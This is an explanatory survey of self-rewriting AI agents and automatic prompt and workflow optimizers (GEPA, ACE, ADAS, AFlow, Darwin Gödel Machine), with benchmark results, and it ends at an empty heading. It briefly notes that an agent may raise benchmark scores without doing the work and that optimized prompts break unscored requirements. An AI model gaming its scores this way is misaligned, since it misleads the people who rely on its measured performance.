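# AI agents that rewrite their own code, prompts and scaffolding

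## What a self-rewriting agent is and how the loop works

A self-rewriting agent is a program that uses a language model to do a task, such as fixing software bugs, and changes its own instructions, tools or code to do the task better next time. It usually leaves the language model unchanged and edits only the software around the model. Most of these agents work on programming, because a programming agent already has the skills to edit its own code, which is just another folder of files.

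People tried to build self-rewriting programs long before language models existed. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as pieces of Lisp code that it could modify and test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that EURISKO relied heavily on its user to interpret the output and prune unproductive rules. Other early systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, a space so large that useful changes were hard to find. A language model can read a program and a record of its failures, then write a change that at least looks sensible. But it is still hard, as it was with EURISKO, to tell without a human judge whether the change helped.

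### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot run commands or retain anything from one call to the next. To turn it into an agent, a programmer writes a program that calls it in a loop.

A minimal coding agent has two tools, a shell that runs typed commands and a file editor that replaces one piece of text in a file with another. The agent's program first sends the model a prompt that contains the task (say, fixing a date parser that fails in leap years), a description of the two tools and the format for requesting them. The model replies with a request to list the files in the project. The program recognises the request, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The same steps repeat as the model requests to open a file, then to change two lines, then to run the tests. The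 loop ends when the model's reply marks the work as finished or when the run reaches a limit on turns, time or money.

Everything in that description except the model is the scaffold. (Many papers from 2026 call it the harness.) Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the base model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and Σ (sigma) stands for the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Control logic is the code that decides what runs when and what the agent may not do. The running conversation is part of neither θ nor Σ and disappears when the task ends, so an agent that tries a second approach after a failed test has adapted without modifying itself. A self-modification is a change to Σ that later versions inherit.

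Nearly all the systems in this field change Σ and hold θ fixed. In slightly simplified notation, version t turns into version t+1 like this:

Σₜ₊₁ = U(Σ₁, …, Σₜ; Eₜ), θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

Eₜ is the evidence from running version t, such as logs, scores, critiques and proposed edits. U is the rule that turns the evidence into the next scaffold. It takes all the earlier scaffolds as input, not only the latest, because a system may return to an old version and branch from there.

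The scaffold, Σ, can change a model's scores a great deal. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in a neutral scaffold and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. But testers can disagree on which scaffold scores higher. On the official leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.5 reached 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports the opposite order for the same model and version of the test, with 57.3% in Codex and 76.4% in Terminus 2. Differences in the testers' set-ups, perhaps in time limits or reasoning effort, presumably explain the reversal. A comparison of two scaffolds therefore means little unless the same tester ran both under the same conditions.

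### One turn of the loop

In an invented example of an improvement step, the minimal agent has attempted 60 bug-fixing tasks and solved 36. These are the search tasks, whose scores guide the choice of versions.

A model, which can be the same base model with a different prompt, reads the logs of the 24 failures. It finds the same problem in seven of them. The agent used the editor to replace a line that occurred several times in the file, and the editor changed the first occurrence, which was the wrong one. The agent then ran the tests, saw an unrelated error and tried to fix that instead.

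The model proposes that the editor reject any replacement whose target occurs more than once and return the line number of every occurrence. It makes this change in a copy of the agent's code, writing a dozen lines in the editor and one sentence in the prompt to explain the rejection. The original is the parent and the edited copy is the child.

The system first runs a quick check that the child still starts, calls its tools and finishes properly. The child passes, so it attempts the 60 tasks and solves 41. Five of the seven accidents are gone, one other failed task now succeeds, and one task that the parent solved now fails. The system keeps the child and stores its code and score in an archive, and a later turn can start from any version stored there. If the child had solved 33, a simple system would have discarded it. A version's lineage is the chain of versions from the first agent down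 to that version.

The child's improvement from 36 solved tasks to 41 may be due to chance. Language models answer with some randomness, so a second run of the unchanged parent would not solve exactly the same 36 tasks. The parent and child had different results on seven tasks, and the child solved six of those. If the edit had no effect and each of the seven was equally likely to go either way, the child would still solve at least six of them one time in sixteen. Fifty useless edits would produce about three such results on average. Careful studies therefore also test the final version on held-out tasks, which play no part in the search.

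Real edits are often about as modest as the invented one. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes two that its system, ELITE, combined in one child. The first let the agent read a command's complete output, and the second reported the command's exit status, the number that signals whether a program succeeded or failed. The same experiment shows why an edit shouldn't be trusted just because it looks reasonable. From one parent that solved 60.0% of 60 tasks, the system produced seven children, each with a different focused edit. When the researchers scored them afterwards, six solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the tasks, while the seventh solved only two tasks (3.3%).

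Identifying that seventh child by its score takes time and money. In the usual pattern, which Ren and colleagues call evaluate-and-select, testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N complete agent runs. In their comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a well-known agent that edits its own code, used 810 runs and about 43 hours, though it cost only about $45 with a cheap base model. Unlike most systems, ELITE avoids these runs by inspecting the candidates' code and combining compatible changes, with automatic checks that the result still works.

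### What the agent may change, and which program changes it

Systems differ in how much of Σ they open to editing. The faulty editor from the example illustrates what each choice allows.

The narrowest systems can change only a prompt. The best fix they can make is to add advice, such as a reminder to check that the target text is unique, which the model may not follow. Other systems can change the workflow, which is the arrangement of calls to the model and its tools. They could add a second call that inspects every edit before the tests run. ADAS and AFlow, which search over workflows written as code, can make this kind of change.

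A system that can edit all of the agent's code can repair the editor itself. SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) and the Darwin Gödel Machine work at this level. The broadest systems can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. If reading failure logs one at a time hides repeated causes, such a system might rewrite its analysis step to group the failures first, which might help it find later faults faster. Hyperagents, a 2026 design, puts the code that solves tasks and the code that improves it into one editable program.

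Each wider scope includes the narrower ones, since an agent that may rewrite all its code may also rewrite its prompts. It also adds ways for a rewrite to break the agent. When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's automatic validity checks, its average score over three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

In many systems, a separate meta agent rewrites the task agent, which solves the scored tasks and has no part in its own redesign. *SIA*, a 2026 paper on updating scaffolds and weights together, lists what a meta agent typically rewrites: the system prompt, the code that dispatches tool calls, the retry policy and the code that extracts the answer. If the meta agent never changes, the same designer makes every edit, however many times the task agent is rewritten.

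A self-editing agent fixes bugs in other people's repositories and also edits the code in its own. Getting better at editing therefore helps it with both the next bug report and the next self-modification. The benefit to self-modification is why people connect such agents with recursive self-improvement, in which gains make the system better at producing further gains. The term "self-editing" is slightly imprecise, because the agent normally edits a copy of its code and usually can't change some parts of the surrounding system. ELITE, for example, rejects any edit outside a permitted part of the code.

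### Tests in place of proofs

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would go further than any of these systems. Every part of the program is open to rewriting, including the part that searches for rewrites and the theorem prover that judges them. It adopts a rewrite only after proving, from axioms about its hardware, environment and reward, that the switch will raise its expected future reward. As Ren and colleagues explain, the proof has to account for all the self-modifications that could follow. This would keep the machine from adopting a version that only scored well by chance, but nobody has built a full Gödel machine. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some real improvements may have no proof within the machine's axioms, so it could not adopt them. For agents based on language models, no one knows how to write axioms that could be used to prove that a new sentence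 in a prompt will make a network with billions of weights fix more bugs. Testing the new version on sixty bugs takes only a few hours, so practical systems accept changes based on test results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's design, uses benchmark scores instead of proofs. Scores are less certain than proofs because they are estimates from a sample of tasks, and an agent may find ways to raise them without doing the work.

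### The benchmarks

Four public benchmarks supply many of these scores. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real issue from an open-source Python project and runs tests on the agent's fix. It has 500 human-validated tasks from an original 2,294, according to Digital Applied (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, solved 95.0%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) drew from Anthropic's documentation. That leaves only about two dozen tasks unsolved, so an experimenter who wants to see a scaffold improve has to pick a weaker model or a harder test.

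SWE-bench Pro is the harder successor. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public, with reference solutions that change an average of 107 lines across four files, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. A task counts as resolved only if the new tests, which failed on the original code, now pass and the old tests still pass. The best models resolved about 23% of tasks in the benchmark's first results. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had reached 80.3% and Fable 5 80.0% in the same R&D World table, while the top entry on Scale's own leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.1, scores 61.5%. In September, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* found no entry for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

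The makers of the coding tool Aider publish Polyglot, a set of 225 hard exercises in six programming languages. A model gets two attempts at each exercise and sees the test results if the first attempt fails, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*. The highest published scores, both from 2025 models, are 89.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in a user's post on Hugging Face, and 88.0% for GPT-5, listed in LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot*.

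Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete tasks on a real command line. One task, which Vals AI reproduces, is to train a text classifier on restaurant and shop reviews. The classifier must stay under 150 megabytes and reach 62% accuracy on hidden data. Scores depend heavily on the benchmark's version, and Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on version 3.0. The benchmark's makers released version 3.0 in July 2026 because the old tasks no longer distinguished between the best models. On version 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 64.8%.

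Scores in papers on self-rewriting agents rarely match those on these leaderboards. Ren and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 in mini-swe-agent, a small public scaffold, where it solved 70.0% of their subset of SWE-bench Verified before any rewriting. The older Opus 4.8 scores 88.6% on the full set. After ten rounds of rewriting, six of which produced an accepted child, Opus 5.5 solved 78.0% of the subset. The result is the eight-point gain, since the model and tasks stayed the same. Neither score is a good measure of how well Opus 5.5 fixes bugs.

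## Optimizing prompts automatically

A prompt optimizer is a program that searches for better instructions for a language model without changing the rest of the scaffold. Prompts are an easy part of the scaffold to optimize automatically because they are short, anyone can read them, and a bad one rarely stops the agent from running.

### The procedure

To optimize a prompt, a developer first defines a score, a function that takes the system's answer to a task and returns a number between 0 and 1. For an arithmetic question, it might return 1 if the final number is right and 0 otherwise. The developer then splits the available examples into training, validation and test sets. The optimizer may study the training examples in full, including the correct answers, but it uses the validation examples only to compare prompts. The training and validation examples are search tasks, and the test examples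 are the held-out tasks.

Then the loop starts. A model writes one or more candidate prompts, the system attempts the validation examples with each candidate, the optimizer keeps the best, and the next round builds on it. In slightly simplified notation, the goal is to find the prompts

Π* = arg max E[ μ(Φ(x; Π, θ), m) ], with at most B rollouts

Φ is the system, Π is its prompts, and θ is the frozen weights. x is a task, m is whatever the scorer needs to judge the answer (usually the correct result), and μ is the score. E is the average over all tasks of this kind, which the optimizer can only estimate from its examples. A rollout is one run of the system on one task.

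Nearly all of the call budget goes into testing prompts. The minimal optimizer in *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) writes one prompt per round and tests it on n validation examples, so I rounds take I × (n + 1) calls. With 20 rounds and 50 examples, that is 1,020 calls, only 20 of which write prompts.

### From OPRO to TextGrad

The Automatic Prompt Engineer of 2022 is the simplest form of this loop. The program shows a model a few solved examples, the model proposes instructions that would lead to such answers, and the program keeps the instruction with the best score. Most later methods give the model more information for writing the next candidate.

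OPRO, introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives a model a list of past prompts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, together with a few sample tasks, and asks for up to eight new prompts per round. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 34.0% with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which raised the score to 80.2%. This version of PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions, which may be why a few words mattered so much. The method also needs a capable model to write the prompts. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tried it with LLaMa-2 models and reports that small models are limited as optimizers.

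Promptbreeder, another Google DeepMind system from 2023, keeps a population of prompts and produces new ones with "mutation prompts", instructions for rewriting a prompt. The mutation prompts evolve too, so the system can change part of its own improvement procedure, but that part is only text, and the evolutionary program that uses it is fixed.

In DSPy, which researchers at Stanford released in 2023, the programmer declares the steps of a program with their inputs and outputs, and an optimizer fills in the prompts. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes the main optimizers. BootstrapFewShot runs the program on training examples and adds the successful runs to the prompt as demonstrations. COPRO rewrites only the instructions, using only scores as feedback. MIPROv2 searches over instructions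 and demonstrations together with Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that uses past scores to predict which untried combination is worth testing. SIMBA compares successful and failed runs and has a model write a rule based on the difference.

TextGrad replaces the bare score with criticism. Engineers train a neural network by computing derivatives that show how each weight contributed to an error, but *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) points out that a system made of model calls and tools has no derivatives to compute. The "gradient" in TextGrad's name is therefore an analogy. A model criticizes the output, and further model calls carry the criticism back through the system's steps, turning it into advice on each prompt.

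### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with an evolving pool of prompts, and many studies from 2026 compare their results against it. It is based on the idea that the record of a run often shows what went wrong, while a score of 0 does not. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEPA* that a model can learn more by reading this record than through reinforcement learning from a single score. The record includes the model's reasoning and tool calls, as well as text produced during scoring, such as a compiler's error message.

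GEPA works on systems with several components, each with its own prompt. The pool at first holds only the original system. Each round then goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a parent from the pool and one of its components, taking the components in turn.
2. It runs the parent on a small batch of training examples and records what the chosen component received, reasoned and returned, along with the score and any written feedback.
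3. A model reads the component's current prompt and these records, works out what caused the failures, and writes a new prompt for that component. The other prompts stay as they were.
4. GEPA runs the child on the same batch. If the child's average beats the parent's, GEPA tests it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it drops the child.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest validation average.

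One of the systems in the paper answers questions that need facts from more than one document. After a first search, a component writes the query for a second one. Its original prompt was a single sentence that asked for a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA replaced it with instructions to look for what the first search missed and to avoid paraphrasing the question. The new prompt includes an example in which the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the component should search for the region. GEPA derived this advice more or less from seeing the component fail several times.

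The choice of parent in the first step is the other distinctive part. Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these scores on three validation tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| P2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| P3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

An optimizer that chooses by average score keeps only P2. P1 evidently contains something that helps with task 1, and P3 something that helps with task 2, but the next child would inherit neither. GEPA keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one task, so it keeps all three. It then removes any prompt if another scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A fourth prompt with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would tie for the best score on task 3 but be removed, because P2 does better on the other two tasks. GEPA then picks the parent at random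 from the remaining prompts, with each prompt's chance proportional to the number of tasks it leads. P1, P2 and P3 lead one task each, so each has a one-in-three chance.

The rule can pass over the prompt with the highest average score. A prompt that scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 would average 0.70, more than any other, but GEPA would not build on it because it would not have the top score on any task. It would stay in the pool and could still win at the end. When tasks are marked only right or wrong, the rule can't exclude the prompt with the best average, because every prompt that solves a task shares the top score on it. In the GEPA paper's own comparison, on four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, the rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always building on the prompt with the best average gained about 6 points, and keeping a shortlist of the top four gained about 5.

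The main experiments covered six tasks. HotpotQA asks questions that take several searches to answer, and HoVer asks for evidence on claims that also span several documents. IFBench tests whether answers obey checkable instructions. In PUPA the system has to get help from an outside model without giving away private details. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are mathematics. The rival from reinforcement learning was GRPO, which has the model attempt each task several times and shifts its weights towards the attempts that scored best. These are the test scores of Qwen3 8B, in percent:

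| Task | Original prompts | GRPO (24,000 rollouts) | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
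| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 raised the average from 53.0% to 58.7%, TextGrad to 59.1% and GEPA to 65.2%. Merging components from different lineages raised GEPA's average further, to 66.4%, but with Qwen3 8B it lowered GEPA's average to 52.4%.

The paper's best-known figure, up to 35 times fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning, comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompts after 678 rollouts. That comparison favors GEPA because GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, ended below its starting point there. When each method's full budget is counted, GEPA still used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts, and it scored lower than GRPO only on AIME-2025.

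Reinforcement learning can also train a model to write prompts, as *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* did with GRPO for an agent whose weights stayed frozen. The agent's F1 score on HotpotQA, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose by 11 points. The method also gained more from additional rollouts than reflective search did, though it helped little on school mathematics. GEPA's advantage may therefore hold mostly when few rollouts are available.

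### ACE and the danger of full rewrites

GEPA has a model write the chosen prompt anew each time. That works for a page or two of instructions but is riskier for an agent that collects notes over dozens of tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites the whole file of notes as it goes. In a test on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email and file storage, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (word fragments) by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent managed with no notes.

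ACE keeps a playbook, a list of short items such as strategies, facts about an app's interface and common mistakes. Each item has an identifier and counters for how often it helped or harmed. The same model plays three roles. As Generator it attempts a task and marks which items were useful or misleading, as Reflector it draws lessons from the attempt, and as Curator it turns the lessons into a few new or amended items. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole list, and a separate step removes near-duplicate items.

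Most of ACE's gain comes from making small edits instead of full rewrites. On AppWorld's easier test set, ACE raised the average of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 53.3% to 56.9% with full rewrites and to 70.3% with small edits. Across both test sets, ACE raised the average from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. With the stronger GPT-5.1 on two financial tasks, ACE raised the score from 73.3% to 82.8%, and GEPA raised it only to 73.8%.

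A playbook can also collect wrong lessons. In AppWorld the agent sees whether its code ran, and ACE did nearly as well there without the correct answers as with them. On FiNER, where the agent labels terms in financial reports, it gets no feedback on whether its labels are right. When ACE learned from FiNER's test questions as they came, without the answers, DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. The playbook is also long. On 160 AppWorld tasks ACE sent the model 59 million input tokens, compared with 27 million for GEPA, although providers charge much less for text that repeats from call to call.

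### When optimization adds nothing

GEPA's gains are real, but it is unclear whether reflection produces them. Chen reran GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini, and the average score on the same six tasks rose from 50.2% to 61.1%, close to the original gain. The minimal optimizer, which uses no traces and only shows a model randomly chosen examples before asking for a prompt, also reached 61.1%, with 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA scored higher on HotpotQA (65.0% against 59.0%) and LiveBench-Math, while the minimal optimizer scored higher on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA. These were single runs, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one method is better.

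The HotpotQA gap looks more reliable. With six times as many rollouts, the simple search reached 63.7% and still didn't catch up. The trace may help because a wrong answer on HotpotQA can come from any of several steps and reading the trace can show which one, though Chen did not test that explanation separately. On PUPA, the trace may have done harm. GEPA's prompt ran to 6,074 characters and included special cases from the training examples that did not fit the test examples, while the simple search's prompt had 1,459 characters and one general rule. Like any method that selects by validation score, the simple search can overfit the validation set. Its winning IFBench prompt scored 96.7% on a small validation set and 51.5% on the test.

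Older methods look worse. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including OPRO, Promptbreeder and DSPy-style bootstrapping, allowing each about 100 candidate prompts and 20 training questions. Of 72 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% scored below the unoptimized prompt. But all six methods helped on one of the four tasks, HelpSteer2, where the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. That task rewards a structured assessment in a fixed data format, which Haiku can produce but doesn't unless asked. On the other three tasks, which accept free prose, no method gained more than 1.1 points on average.

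One paper proposes a quick check before any long search: write 10 to 20 prompts, try them on 20 questions, and go on only if the best beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points. The check sorted the paper's four tasks correctly. But the best of 20 prompts on 20 questions will often look 2 points better by luck, and the paper attributes many of its failed runs to noisy scores from 20 questions, so a negative result is probably more informative than a positive one.

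The same paper tested whether a system's prompts need to be optimized together, an assumption that is a large part of the case for DSPy and TextGrad. For pipelines of two model calls, it tried all 100 combinations of ten prompts for the first call and ten for the second. The best prompt for one call hardly depended on the prompt used for the other, and the interaction between the two prompts explained at most 2.2% of the variation in scores. If that holds for larger systems, GEPA loses little by changing one component at a time. Agents that pass code or share files may well behave differently.

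Some evidence suggests that current models no longer need optimized prompts. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that already answered 97.4% of a set of science questions correctly; its answers got worse after the optimizer added a clause about the answer format. In a mathematics contest, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a larger model beat a smaller one by 8 points with the same number of attempts, while no change of prompt moved the score by more than about 2. The coin-flip paper offers the explanation that developers now train models to reason in steps and use tools, which prompts once had to tell them to do. OPRO's advice to take a deep breath would be an example of an instruction that this training has made redundant.

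The chess study, however, suggests that a model's strength alone doesn't predict whether a better prompt exists, or whether a given optimizer will find it. Lesort and colleagues ran six optimizers on eight models, using puzzles hard enough that even the best model failed most of them, which left plenty of room to improve. Four models showed no significant gain from any optimizer. They included the two strongest, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2, and the weakest, GPT-4o Mini. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9% with SIMBA. Adding successful runs to the prompt as demonstrations lowered Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

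Elaborate methods don't always work best for small models. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested seven such models on sorting queries by subject and rejecting those that fit no subject. Plain demonstrations worked best for four of the models, and GEPA for none. The amount of training data also matters. With 30 training examples, *MAGE* (2026) found that carefully written fixed prompts beat every reflective optimizer it tested.

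An optimized prompt can also score higher while breaking requirements that the score doesn't measure. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), prompts from three optimizers led the model to write out its reasoning before answering, which violated a format rule still in the prompt. Under a tight length limit, which the optimizers' scores did not take into account, the reasoning left too little room for the answer in 14% to 47% of responses. With a looser limit, the same prompts were more accurate than the original and did almost no harm to the content.

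Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined thousands of individual edits by MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA to see which kinds help. In their main analysis, only two of 60 associations remained significant after correction for multiple testing, both on tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Adding irrelevant or redundant text was associated with a loss of about 6 points, and telling the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of about 6. Optimizers usually change several things at once, so these correlations don't establish that either kind of edit caused the difference.

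### What the defenders answer

Much of the negative evidence comes from tasks that a model completes in one answer or a few fixed steps. The coin-flip paper tested neither GEPA nor ACE, and Chen's audit leaves out code generation, tool use and long interactive tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a task like HotpotQA often needs only a short instruction. They expect ACE to help where the agent needs detailed knowledge of a field, a set of tools or a particular environment. For example, an agent working with a company's database may need to know which column is wrongly left empty, which the model would not have learned in training.

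Some large gains do come from such settings. Strands Agents' *Introducing Harness Optimizer* reports a rise from 72.6% to 95.8% on AppWorld and from 56.5% to 67.5% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, after optimizing system prompts, tool descriptions and skill files. The jedi.be blog post *Self Tuning Context* cites a result in which GEPA raised Claude Haiku from 79% to 98% on tasks in code repositories. It credits instructions that record what the model could not work out alone, which is a better explanation than clever wording. But given Chen's audit, a plain generate-and-select search on the same tasks is needed before crediting reflection for gains like these.

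Better models may also write better prompts. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) found that its method improved with stronger optimizer models. With GPT-5 as the optimizer, it had the best overall score, ahead of ACE and GEPA, but ACE did better with smaller optimizers. Progress in models could therefore leave less room for improvement on simple tasks while making the search more effective on hard ones. The reflective loop is also not restricted to prompts. By July 2026, GEPA's lead author was presenting the approach as a way to improve the rest of the scaffold and the model's weights too (Agrawal, 2026, *Self-Improvement of Context, Harness, and Model Weights through Reflective Optimization*).

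## Searching for better workflows with a separate designer

A search over workflows can add checks that a better prompt could only tell the model to perform. Suppose an agent must write a program that turns one colored grid into another, given a few worked examples. A workflow can call the model five times, run all five programs on the examples, drop the ones that fail, and send the rest back to the model with the error messages.

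Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, argue for searching directly over code that defines a workflow. Python can express any computation, so the search space contains every possible workflow, including its prompts, tools and loops. Language models already write Python well, and people can read the result. GPTSwarm (2024) instead treats a workflow as a graph of model calls and uses reinforcement learning to choose the connections, which leaves parts such as the tools fixed. Testing gets expensive when searching over code, because one candidate may call the model dozens of times per question.

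### ADAS

Hu and colleagues call the research area ADAS and their algorithm Meta Agent Search, though later papers often use ADAS for both. They give the meta agent a small framework, under 100 lines, with functions for calling a model and formatting prompts. To create an agent, the meta agent only has to write one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. Each iteration goes as follows:

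1. The meta agent reads the archive, which holds the code and score of every agent so far. It starts with well-known hand-made designs, such as one that has several copies of a model debate.
2. It describes an idea for an "interestingly new" agent and writes the code.
3. It reviews its own proposal twice, looking for mistakes and for too close a resemblance to earlier agents.
4. The system runs the new agent on the search tasks. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error and tries to repair it, up to five times.
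5. The agent goes into the archive with its score.

GPT-4o played the meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 powered the task agents. After 30 iterations on each of four benchmarks, the best agents had these scores on held-out questions:

| Benchmark | Best hand-made design | Five answers, combined | OPRO (prompt only) | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension, F1) | 65.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
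| MGSM (school mathematics in many languages) | 39.0 | 28.2 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 30.5 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The last two gains over OPRO are smaller than the margins of error (about ±3 points). Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer those questions. That seems right, since a workflow can catch arithmetic errors but can't supply facts the model lacks.

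They also tested the method on small, easy puzzles from ARC, the grid task described above. The best agent solved 13.7%, against 8.0% for the best hand-made design. It writes five programs, keeps those that pass at least one example, collects comments from several simulated experts, refines each program three times and makes a final choice from the top three. In the published code, a step meant to remove redundancy from the comments splits them into single words and puts the words in a Python set. This drops repeats and loses the order, so the call that refines the program receives a jumble of words. The agent still had the highest score, but we can't tell which steps helped from a single score per agent.

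A run cost about $500 on ARC and $300 on each of the other benchmarks, mostly for running the candidates.

### AFlow

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) also represent workflows as code in *AFlow*, but they replace the search method. They argue that a growing list of past designs loses information and gives the designer poor guidance. AFlow instead uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each node in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow, including its code and prompts, and each branch is one edit, just as nodes in a game tree are positions and branches are moves.

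The root is a template with one model call and no instructions. AFlow runs it five times on a fifth of the data and keeps as search tasks the questions whose scores varied most, presumably because questions that always get the same result don't help compare workflows. It then repeats four steps for up to 20 rounds.

The first is selection. AFlow picks a parent at random from the best workflows so far plus the root, with these probabilities:

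P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

Here n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the score of candidate i and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every candidate an equal share and the second favors high scores, with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4. If the formula takes scores in percent, two workflows scoring 90% and 88% and a root scoring 84% have about a 59%, 30% and 11% chance of being selected. The root can always be selected, so the search can start again from there if it gets stuck.

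In the second step, expansion, a designer model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments) reads the parent's code, logs of its answers, and a record of every edit already tried on it. The designer then makes one change. It may rewrite a prompt, rearrange the code, or add an "operator", a ready-made piece such as *Ensemble*, which combines several answers, or *Test*, which runs generated code.

Third, AFlow evaluates the child by running it five times on the search tasks and computing the average and spread of its scores.

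The last step is backpropagation. In a game program, this step normally updates the value of every position above the new result in the tree. AFlow instead adds the child's score to a global list for later selection, and gives the parent a record of the edit, the score and whether the child did better. When AFlow next selects that parent, the designer can see which edits have already failed.

In a run on GSM8K, AFlow added an operator in some rounds and changed a prompt in others on the way to its best workflow. One failed edit added a review step that changed answers without further reasoning. Another rephrased the problems and overemphasized the word "discount". When Zhang and colleagues removed the ready-made operators, AFlow still reached 93.1% and built something like an ensemble on its own.

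With GPT-4o mini running the workflows, AFlow averaged 80.3% across six benchmarks in question answering, coding and mathematics. A single call to the model averaged 72.8%, voting among five answers (self-consistency) averaged 76.0%, and ADAS averaged 67.2%. The paper reports relative gains of 5.7% over hand-made designs and 19.5% over ADAS, which equal 4.3 and 13.1 percentage points.

The best-known cost result comes from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. These are the costs of running the test portion once:

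| Model | Method | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single call | 93.9% | $0.637 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Single call | 88.6% | $0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | AFlow workflow | 93.9% | $0.029 |
| GPT-4o mini | Single call | 87.0% | $0.022 |
| GPT-4o mini | Five answers with a vote | 91.6% | $0.179 |
| GPT-4o mini | AFlow workflow | 94.7% | $0.051 |

DeepSeek with a workflow matched GPT-4o at 4.55% of the cost. Most of that saving comes from the cheaper model, since DeepSeek without a workflow costs about 2% as much as GPT-4o. Adding the workflow more than doubled DeepSeek's cost and helped it solve about seven more of the roughly 131 problems. That may well be a good trade, but the figures exclude the cost of searching for the workflow.

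### Whether the search pays for itself

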